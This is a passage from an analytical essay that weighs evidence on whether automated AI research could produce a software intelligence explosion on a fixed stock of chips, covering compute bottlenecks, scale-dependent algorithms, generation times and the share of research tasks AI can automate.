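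Economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee rather than the median one. Their median answer was six times. If that is right and holds without more chips, a cap of 5.7 is already too low. But eight people's guesses about a situation none of them has seen are weak evidence, and so is Davidson's intuition that a cap below ten is implausible. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

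His most important reply is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Labour and experiments would then grow together, and neither would be a bottleneck. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for research runs and final runs in the same proportion. If researchers must test ideas on models that use, say, 1% of the laboratory's compute, they can run only a hundred such tests at once, however efficient the algorithms become.

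Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments researchers could run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is fair evidence that researchers can do without some of them, but it doesn't show how many, because the research workforce also grew and may have made up for the loss.

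Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs and could probably learn to do it better. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Moshi's developers used most of their compute on a few big runs, although small runs needed very little. This may be partly because human attention is scarce. A laboratory with a few thousand researchers often has good reason to run one large test instead of designing a clever series of small ones, but a laboratory with millions of researchers might do the opposite.

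AI researchers could also choose their experiments better, design them more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. In some situations, AI systems can already predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. In the constant-elasticity formula, getting ten times as much information from each chip has the same effect as having ten times as many chips, so it would raise a cap of 32 to 320. Avoiding outright failures looks likely to save much less, since failed runs used only about a tenth of Moshi's development compute. Most of the gain would have to come from skipping experiments that run properly but yield little information. These gains would run out once AI had made experiments about as informative as they can be, and progress would then slow again as new ideas became harder to find.

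Some improvements need few compute-heavy experiments. Davidson mentions better tools around a finished model and systems that generate their own training data. He argues that the formula treats research as limited by its weakest part, when a single good route to progress might be enough. To sustain the feedback loop, however, one of these routes would have to keep yielding gains through many doublings, and nobody has shown that any would.

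Past growth in compute and research labour provides another argument against a low cap. A reader commenting on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum version of Davidson's post, pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. Research labour had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Compute per unit of labour had therefore risen 10,000- to 100,000-fold without either becoming a hard limit.

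This is hard to reconcile with a ρ of −0.4. If the two inputs have equal weight today, the formula implies that a 1% increase in research labour in 2012 would have sped up progress by only about 0.02%. That is hard to believe of the year AlexNet was developed. With a ρ of −0.2, the figure is about 0.1%, which still seems low but is more plausible.

Davidson found the argument convincing against the simple version of the formula, but weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown by orders of magnitude. Both his replies and Whitfill and Wu's results leave open how large an experiment must be before its result can be trusted at the frontier.

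### The odds of an explosion on fixed chips

Davidson tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defines this strictly, as software improvements equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in compute in under a year, with no new hardware.

Around the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave roughly even odds that an explosion driven only by software is feasible. He set a lower bar for an explosion, a gain of more than 500-fold beyond the existing trend, or about five years of algorithmic progress. He estimated that efficiency was rising three- to fourfold a year, hardware about fourfold, and research labour about 1.6-fold after allowing for the difficulty of working in parallel.

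Greenblatt then needed to know how much of the progress came from labour. Based on guesses and some poll questions, he thought researchers would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute. If ρ is zero, this gives compute a weight of 0.4, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, and leaves 0.6 for labour. His first calculation from these numbers contained a mistake, which another forum user corrected. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, the corrected calculation is:

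r = ln 3.5 ÷ (0.4 · ln 4 + 0.6 · ln 1.6) ≈ 1.5

Only labour would grow during a software explosion, so r must be multiplied by labour's weight of 0.6. This gives 0.9, just below the threshold of one. If efficiency grows fourfold, the result is 0.99.

In these figures, a doubling of training efficiency counts as a doubling of AI labour. But more efficient training can also produce smarter AI, and Greenblatt came to think that a doubling of efficiency was equivalent to about two doublings of labour. That would raise the figure of 0.9 to 1.8, moving it across the threshold. Even odds seem reasonable because this conversion is poorly known.

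Ho and Whitfill make the same kind of adjustment but give compute a weight of about two thirds. They base this on the share of research spending that goes to compute rather than staff, which equals compute's weight if markets are competitive. Holding the number of chips fixed then cuts their estimates of r to a third, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models, and every estimate falls below one. For progress to accelerate, r before the adjustment would have to exceed 3, compared with about 1.7 under Greenblatt's weight of 0.4. Spending data seem a better basis for the weight than guesses about how people would cope with less compute. But if a doubling of efficiency is worth two doublings of labour, 0.63 becomes about 1.3, so Ho and Whitfill's adjustment does not rule out an explosion either.

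### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. They also suggest testing how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones, which would directly address the disagreement about near-frontier experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest two ways to save money on their proposed trial, which would vary labour as well as compute. One is to use AI researchers instead of people. The other, cheaper still, is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice both. The survey might help establish the relative weights of labour and compute, but it could hardly measure the elasticity, because no manager can tell a 38% improvement from a 41% one.

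Using AI labour looks more promising, because a laboratory can increase it a hundredfold. With fixed chips and equal weights, progress would be about 4 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, 6 times if it is −0.2 and 10 times if it is zero. A well-run trial might distinguish these cases. The AI would have to be capable of most of the research, because otherwise its missing skills would look like a shortage of compute.

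Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether results from small experiments carry over to the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which very few organisations can afford.

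## The size and duration of training runs

The amount of computation in a training run depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they are and how long they run, so a laboratory that stopped buying chips would need more time for a bigger run. This could hold back a software intelligence explosion because some of the best algorithms work well only in very large runs. Training time is also a limit because a successor designed by AI brings no benefit until its training finishes.

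### Algorithms that need large runs

Researchers often assume that a better algorithm cuts the computing power needed for training by the same factor whether the model is small or large. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption on language models. They trained a small, modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

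Most of the individual changes had modest effects. A newer formula inside each layer raised efficiency by 17%, a better way of representing word order by 44%, a modern method of adjusting the weights by 67%, and a change to where the network rescales its internal signals by 87%. The choice of schedule for the size of the weight adjustments made less than 5% difference.

The gains also didn't multiply. When the team reverted four components at once, the individual results implied a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would run worse than a Model T because its other parts were designed for a different engine. The test would therefore exaggerate how much engines have improved.

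The team then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. No model can predict text perfectly, so they looked at the error above an estimated minimum. With C as training compute, this excess error fell in proportion to:

C^(−0.093) for the Transformer

C^(−0.067) for the LSTM

Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so the later refinements behave like fixed multipliers.

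A scale-dependent algorithm is a method whose advantage appears or grows only with large amounts of training compute. One example is correcting the balance between model size and training data. The old balance came from experiments on small models, where it did little harm, but it wasted more and more compute as models grew.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain, the corrected balance for 3.7-fold, and everything else they included for only 2.6-fold, which makes about 3,360-fold in total. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, contribute 88% of the total, measured in doublings.

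This works out to a gain of about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. In runs of only 10^16 operations, the total gain over the same period was about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite somewhat higher rates from the same research, 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. By both sets of figures, efficiency doubled less than half as often in small runs as in large ones.

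The frontier figures are a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million weights. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers well and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might reduce the Transformer's advantage.

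The study covers pretraining up to 2023, and nobody has made a similar breakdown of later progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which put the yearly gain at about sixfold, includes the later stages of training but doesn't separate large runs from small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks with checkable answers, probably also depends on scale. A model that almost never solves a task has few successes to learn from. The argument is plausible, but Forethought acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence.

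### Progress without new inventions

Scale-dependent algorithms can make growing training budgets look like steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word fragment. They assume that this design doubles a Transformer's efficiency at any scale. If a laboratory trained larger and larger models of this kind and changed nothing else, the models would become about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but they would show no progress relative to ordinary Transformers because they would always be exactly twice as efficient.

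Even the assumed doubling may depend on scale. Forethought cites two other papers on the gain from mixture-of-experts. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20, but in both the gain keeps growing with computation.

This affects estimates of r, the return to research, because they divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research input. Any efficiency growth that came from larger training runs would disappear once the runs stopped growing. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's results, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 with a 155-fold gain for runs fixed at 10^18 operations. The doubling time for efficiency rises from about 7 months to about 13. That would roughly halve r, lowering Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 1, even before any allowance for a shortage of experimental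 compute. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from a single invention, the Transformer.

### How far algorithms could go on fixed chips

The usual model of AI progress multiplies algorithmic efficiency, A, by training compute, T. Doubling either one then has the same effect on capability. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case of scale dependence:

capability = min(A, T) · T

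The expression min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000 or a million, adds nothing. Automated researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but the laboratory's models, including the researchers themselves, would stop improving. If the laboratory then obtained ten times as much training compute, capability would rise a hundredfold, because it could also use the better algorithms it had already found.

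Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that AI development follows this equation. A complete stop seems unlikely, since efficiency did improve in Gundlach's small runs, though more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues also answer the pessimistic reading by arguing that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because computing power was growing and laboratories wanted to use it. If chips became scarce, or if a laboratory told its AI to improve itself with a fixed supply of them, research might turn to methods that get more out of small runs. Academic groups already work on such methods to some extent.

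One figure in the same paper supports the reply. The training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which the paper attributes to better algorithms. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a model that is very small by current standards, as fast as the frontier rate the paper cites from Gundlach's team. The Transformer can't explain the drop, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. But GPT-2 was an early model that left plenty of room for tuning, and catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier. The figure suggests that small runs can match older models' performance in rapidly shrinking training time, but it is little evidence of whether a fixed run could produce a much smarter model.

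A freeze would also happen at today's scale, far above 10^18 operations, so any method that helps in runs of the current size would still be available, including those nobody has found yet. Forethought imagines a separate pool of algorithms becoming useful at each new scale, and concludes that scale dependence can support either side. It implies that past progress would have been slower on fixed chips, but it also makes the past a worse guide to the future. If training runs grew from 10^27 to 10^32 operations before an explosion began, AI researchers might find many improvements that don't work today. Nobody knows how many algorithms each pool holds, so this is a reason for uncertainty more than for optimism.

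Large runs also make good algorithms easier to recognise. Forethought imagines a world where nobody discovered the Transformer until 2026. Even a badly built Transformer would then beat an LSTM perhaps 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a well-built one, and researchers could hardly overlook it. In a small test, the same invention might look like a minor improvement. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods could even do worse at small scale and better at large scale. Automated researchers who each have little compute for experiments might discard such methods.

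### What recent models show

Evidence from Anthropic suggests a weaker limit. In December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

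So a laboratory can advance the frontier without the enormous training runs that outsiders had assumed. If outsiders have overestimated the size of these runs by more and more over time, researchers who relied on those figures have underestimated how fast algorithms are improving, and their estimates of r are too low.

But this doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. A run below 10^26 operations can still be several times larger than the previous one and more than 7,000 times larger than the 2023 runs in Gundlach's extrapolation, which is easily large enough for scale-dependent algorithms to work. More importantly, final training runs use only a small part of a laboratory's computing power. The better algorithms came from experiments, and Anthropic was probably running more of those each year, since the world's stock of AI chips was growing about 3.3-fold annually. Kaplan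 still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how Anthropic allocated its compute at one point in time, which can't show how quickly the total grew while the algorithms improved.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the prediction errors of 13 of the company's models after pretraining. OpenAI had tested the models on code from its own codebase that it kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and found that the error, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

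The acceleration is striking, although the steep part covers less than a year. It could come from larger runs, better algorithms or better data, and we can't tell from the errors alone how much each contributed. Scale-dependent algorithms make this harder, because a new method and a larger run may each help little without the other. The most useful additional data would be the training compute of each model. AI companies hold this data, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), by James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses the case for making it public.

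### Generation time

Jones's law, as used to estimate r, assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, an AI system has to find the improvement, and someone or something has to build it into a new system before that system can look for the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. Improving the program that connects a model to its tools may take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

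Ord proves that generation time decides whether growth can reach infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Let τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and so on be the lengths of successive generations, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ the gains in capability that they bring. There is a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + … adds up to a finite time

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound

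Each generation adds a finite amount, so a finite number of generations can't add up to infinity. Reaching infinity in a finite time would therefore take infinitely many generations, which can fit only if they get shorter quickly enough.

For example, if the nth generation lasts 1/n years, the total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. If the nth generation lasts 1/n² years, all the generations together take about 1.64 years. Capability then reaches infinity in that time even if the gains shrink as 1/n, because the sum of those gains still grows without limit.

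A falling doubling time is therefore not enough to make capability infinite in a finite time. If every generation takes three months but each brings a much larger gain than the last, the doubling time shrinks towards zero and growth is faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at every date.

### Solomonoff's example with a floor

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of a singularity. Suppose that AI does all the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... is four, so computers would be infinitely fast after four years.

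As Ord notes, the example leaves out a lot. Faster chips have required more and more researchers and money, factories take time to build, and physics eventually sets a limit. Even if none of this mattered, a minimum generation time would prevent the singularity. If no doubling can take less than a month, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. Growth then settles at twelve doublings a year, which is about 4,000-fold.

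The outcome depends heavily on where the floor lies:

| Shortest possible doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain | Eventual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 48 months | 48 months | Infinite at 48 months |
| 1 month | 51.5 months | 61.5 months | 4,096-fold |
| 3 months | 63 months | 93 months | 16-fold |
| 6 months | 84 months | 144 months | 4-fold |

If each generation takes at least one month, the singularity disappears, but a thousandfold gain is delayed by less than four months. With a six-month minimum, the same gain takes three years longer. Whether growth ever becomes infinite therefore matters much less than how short a generation can get.

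### Can training get much faster?

In Ord's account of their argument, Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that each make small changes to their design and training process so that the next one trains and runs slightly faster. If this speedup could continue forever at a sufficient rate, infinitely many generations would fit into a finite time and the supply of AI labour would become infinite. Eth and Davidson don't suggest that it could continue forever, and Ord expects training time to reach a limit.

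Suppose efficiency doubles with each generation and the laboratory divides the gain evenly between a shorter run and a better model. Each run then takes about 71% as long as the last. If the first takes three months, all the runs together take at most about ten months, however many there are. But the eleventh lasts less than three days and the twenty-first about two hours, which is too short for an agent that learns by practising on several-hour tasks to finish even one.

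Shorter runs on the same chips use less computation, which is a problem if the best algorithms depend on scale. The eleventh run in this example uses 1/32 of the original computation. In the toy model above, with A already above T, halving the length of a run cuts capability to a quarter instead of a half. A laboratory that relied on scale-dependent methods would have good reason to keep its runs long.

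Progress can still accelerate when the generation time is fixed, because each generation can bring a larger gain than the last. In the earlier example of Jones's law with r at 1.25, where improvements take effect immediately, a thousandfold gain takes 5.8 months and a millionfold gain takes 7.2. If improvements take effect only when a new system arrives, and one arrives every three months, the same gains take about 13 and 20 months. With a new system every month, they take about 9 and 12.

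This calculation probably overstates the delay, since some improvements don't require a new model. Faster code for running a model can increase the number of AI researchers the same day. But Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. An agent that keeps rewriting the program around it, without changing the model itself, is unlikely to improve much.

### The phases of an explosion

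Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation takes less time to develop, approaching machine speed, and the growth rate climbs. When generations can't get any shorter, growth settles at a much higher percentage rate. Finally, AI approaches some limit on its capability and progress levels off.

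This assumes that each generation brings the same percentage gain. If each brought the same absolute gain, growth would become linear once generations stopped getting shorter. If r stayed above one, as in the calculation with Jones's law, growth could keep accelerating after that point.

If Ord's assumption is right, progress accelerates only while generations are getting shorter, and that phase might not carry AI very far. In Solomonoff's example, computers are 8 times as fast as at the start when the acceleration ends if generations can't get shorter than six months, and 32 times as fast if the minimum is one month. Most of the later progress comes at a constant rate, though with a one-month minimum that rate is still 4,000-fold a year.

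Measuring capability alone may not reveal which phase AI is in. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Growth is clearly accelerating, but the numbers don't show whether generations are getting shorter or how much shorter they could become. Ord therefore suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

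## Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

Near-human AI leaves some research to people, who work no faster when the AI improves. If AI instantly does nine weeks of work in a ten-week project whose steps must be done in order, the remaining week limits the speedup to ten times, as Amdahl's law describes. Automating 95% of the work raises the limit to 20 times, and automating 99% raises it to 100 times.

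Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay that doubts very fast takeoffs, suggests that taste, creativity or bureaucracy could make up the last 5%. It grants that AI might allow new ways of working that avoid such bottlenecks, but argues that this takes time. Indian drug companies in the 1990s got around Western research bottlenecks by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes, but this took years of trial and negotiation with regulators.

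A tenfold speed-up would be enormous, but it would happen only once. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over the work that people still do. Raising AI's share of the work from 90% to 95% doubles the maximum speed-up, and raising it from 95% to 97.5% doubles it again. An explosion therefore depends on how quickly people's share keeps halving, though that share need not reach zero.

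### Why an explosion needs both capability and efficiency

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Tadepalli includes all three in a model of AI research with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

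The strength of the bottleneck depends on σ, which here means the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If σ is zero, research needs every task in fixed proportions. If it is higher, extra work on some tasks partly makes up for a shortage of work on others. With unlimited AI labour, the most research that people and AI could do together is:

maximum research capacity = L · h^(−1/(1−σ))

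L is the number of human researchers, and h is the share of tasks left to them. The next table gives this maximum relative to people working alone.

| Tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | about 130,000 times |

The column for σ = 0 matches Amdahl's law. When AI takes over 90% of the tasks, all the researchers can move to the remaining tenth, so ten times as many people work on those tasks as before. The other columns show that Amdahl's limit could be far too low. But nobody has measured σ for research tasks. Tadepalli takes his main value, 0.61, from a model of automation in the wider economy.

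AI labour is also limited. Suppose the chips supply nine times as much research labour as people do, and AI can do 90% of the tasks. Research capacity is then ten times what people would have alone. If AI learns the remaining tasks but becomes no more efficient, capacity stays at ten times, because the same chips have to cover more work. If AI instead becomes a hundred times more efficient but learns no new tasks, capacity rises to about 200 times when σ is 0.61, but stays at ten times when σ is zero.

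Neither kind of progress can therefore replace the other for long. To see how fast each must be, Tadepalli uses Jones's law, with A as the general level of AI technology. Efficiency rises in proportion to A^η (eta), and the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ) (mu). As before, λ reflects duplicated work and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

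λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (capability)

If the efficiency condition fails, AI labour grows too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If the capability condition fails, AI labour may be plentiful, but the tasks left to people increasingly limit the speed of research.

In this model, an explosion is possible even though AI never learns every task, because the human share can keep shrinking without reaching zero. Full automation would remove the capability condition, but it would not be enough to cause an explosion, because the efficiency condition would still apply.

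### From task lengths to a share of research

Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives a rate of return that must exceed one. The efficiency returns are the same quantity as Tadepalli's r, which is the continuous growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research labour, or 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only aggregate shares. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR measures how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, then fits a curve relating an AI model's chance of success to the logarithm of that time.

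Estimating the share of research that AI can do from its time horizon requires two assumptions. One is that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The other is that, for long tasks, the share of working hours in tasks longer than a given length T is proportional to T^(−k), a pattern called a Pareto tail. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people still did 20% of research when the horizon was eight hours, they would do about 8% at 16 hours and 3% at 32.

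The horizon has also grown because of larger training runs, which would stop growing if the supply of chips were fixed. Tadepalli credits software with 46% of the growth. The capability returns are then:

k · s · g_h ÷ [(1 − σ) · g_R] = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86)

This comes to 3.45 with unrounded inputs. The table explains the symbols and gives the range that Tadepalli considers for each input.

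| Input | Main value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth rate of efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold) | 0.42–2.02 |
| Yearly growth rate of research labour (g_R) | 0.86 (2.4-fold) | 0.64–1.15 |
| Yearly growth rate of the time horizon (g_h) | 1.93 (6.9-fold) | 1.57–2.36 |
| Software's share of horizon growth (s) | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Task-length exponent (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

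Both conditions hold with the main values, though the efficiency condition only barely. Tadepalli also drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from these ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the distributions to span the published evidence, and the data are noisy and describe past AI development. The result depends heavily on the ranges he chose. The ranges for k and σ extend much further below the main values than above them, so the median capability returns across the draws are 2.01, well below 3.45.

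### How the result depends on efficiency

Both conditions were met in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, but in none of the slowest fifth. The main estimate of 2.5-fold a year is so close to the threshold that a 7% lower growth rate would reverse the answer.

That estimate is a weighted average of four others. Half the weight goes to the gain that Gundlach's team inferred from the prices of open models, 3.2-fold a year on the test Tadepalli uses. The other three, weighted a sixth each, are a 2.7-fold gain in pretraining language models, a 2.5-fold gain in image recognition, and a gain of only 1.1-fold from the algorithmic improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to work equally well at any scale.

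Leaving out the lowest estimate would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.26, while using it alone would cut them to 0.1. There is a good case for leaving it out, because it concerns the cost of training AI and Tadepalli's condition concerns the cost of running it. But the price-based estimate covers only a small set of open models over less than two years, so 1.26 wouldn't be much more reliable than 1.07.

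### Problems with the capability estimate

The estimate of k rests on very little data. Tadepalli's data included measured human times for 96 tasks, three quarters of which took less than 1.3 hours. He fitted the exponent to the 15 tasks that took more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Fitting it to all tasks longer than one hour gives 0.52 instead of 1.31. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes METR's earlier data for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that the best models had reached in 2025.

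The capability condition can still hold despite some of these errors. Lowering k to 0.52 reduces the returns to about 1.4, and setting σ to zero reduces them to about 1.3. Making both changes reduces them to about 0.5.

Test tasks also don't represent AI research as a whole, which includes projects that last for months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. The formula uses only the growth rate of the horizon, so a constant handicap on messy work would not affect the result, but slower progress on such work would.

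Something other than length may make a task hard for AI. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. An AI system that can program for a week might still be unable to decide which of two results to trust, even if a researcher could do so in ten minutes.

A more direct measure suggests that 3.45 may be too high. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work on its own in March 2026, with people supervising only at a high level, and 26% by August. The remainder fell from 99% to 74%, a yearly rate of about 0.7. If this remainder corresponds to Tadepalli's h, the capability returns are about 2.1, or just under one if only 46% of the improvement is credited to software. Two measurements from one company are not conclusive, and AI also does part of the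 remaining 74%. But the measurements make the capability condition look less likely to hold than Tadepalli's estimate does.

Tadepalli also assumes that each 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the human share of research by a constant percentage. If 2% of research always required people, progress could not accelerate forever. But research capacity could still rise 50-fold if σ is zero, or about 23,000-fold if σ is 0.61, so a small permanent role for people might stop an explosion only after most of the change had happened.

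The most serious omission is experimental compute. Counting it as an input lowers the efficiency returns to 0.8, and holding it fixed, with Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds, would lower them to about 0.27. Training compute enters only through the 46% credited to software, which is calculated as if better algorithms were equally useful at every scale. If the best algorithms need ever larger training runs, less of the growth in capability would continue with a fixed stock of chips.

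Tadepalli acknowledges one omission that works in the other direction, which is the possibility of an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman research taste. An AI system that became far better than any person at choosing research directions would count only as more efficient at that task.

### Low-hanging apples

Tadepalli's model treats research as a set of tasks that people and AI perform again and again. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, instead treat possible improvements as apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree. Once someone has picked an apple, it is gone:

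apples left = q · e^(−H−R) + (1 − q) · e^(−H)

Here q is the share of apples the robot can reach. H and R are the efforts of people and robots, each calculated as the money spent times the rate of finding apples per dollar.

Suppose robots can reach 60% of the apples and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do. A budget that lets people pick 39% of the apples would let robots pick 55%. With twice the budget, people would pick 63%, but robots would pick just under 60%. The cheapest plan is to use robots until half the apples are gone and then switch to people. Picking the first half this way costs about half as much as using people alone, but after the switch, people remove the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as they would have without robots.

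The robot therefore causes a jump in progress but no lasting acceleration. This differs from the usual models, in which AI either multiplies the productivity of human researchers or replaces them. It also means that one AI agent can match a person's work for a week even though two agents would not match two people, because both agents would find the same apples.

Cunningham and Shetty collect examples from early 2026 that fit this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on the training code for a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, AI found two improvements that saved about 1% each. Human researchers had saved 21% with Muon, a new method of adjusting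 the model's weights.

In July, METR (2026) used the same contest to measure the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI, which it calls the expenditure horizon. People needed very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The Decoder reported that the horizon was between zero and $3,000 across six AI runs, compared with about $250,000 of total human effort. AI working alone had therefore contributed little to this problem, though METR did not test people and AI working together. METR thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments, but doubts that a better one would have achieved much larger gains.

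Cunningham and colleagues describe a related limit, which arises when AI is good at improving only some parts of a system. Suppose two necessary processes each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process comes to need almost no computation, overall efficiency only doubles. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end unless AI also learns to improve the other part. A part may also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast.

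### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development without a fast takeoff. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires a closed loop in which each model brings bigger improvements than the last and no friction builds up. He expects friction to prevent this and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

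AI agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together, and this difference is one source of friction. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when gains on one kind of task must not damage others. He also recalls great excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about software that would design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his job. That precedent is weak because today's agents can do much more, but balancing many goals is still difficult.

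Lambert also argues that additional agents bring diminishing returns. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. This limit would disappear if AI could set the tasks itself. Lambert's more lasting objection is that copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. Estimates of r allow for duplicated effort among people, whose training and interests differ, so they may understate the duplication among copies of one AI system.

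People would also still decide which projects get resources. Lambert doesn't consider this a large friction, but he thinks better models will never remove it. A company is unlikely to let AI spend billions of dollars on research without human approval. Together these points make a good case that simple extrapolation overstates the speed-up. They don't show that progress will be linear, because Lambert doesn't estimate how large the losses are or whether better AI would reduce them.

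### When the reach keeps rising

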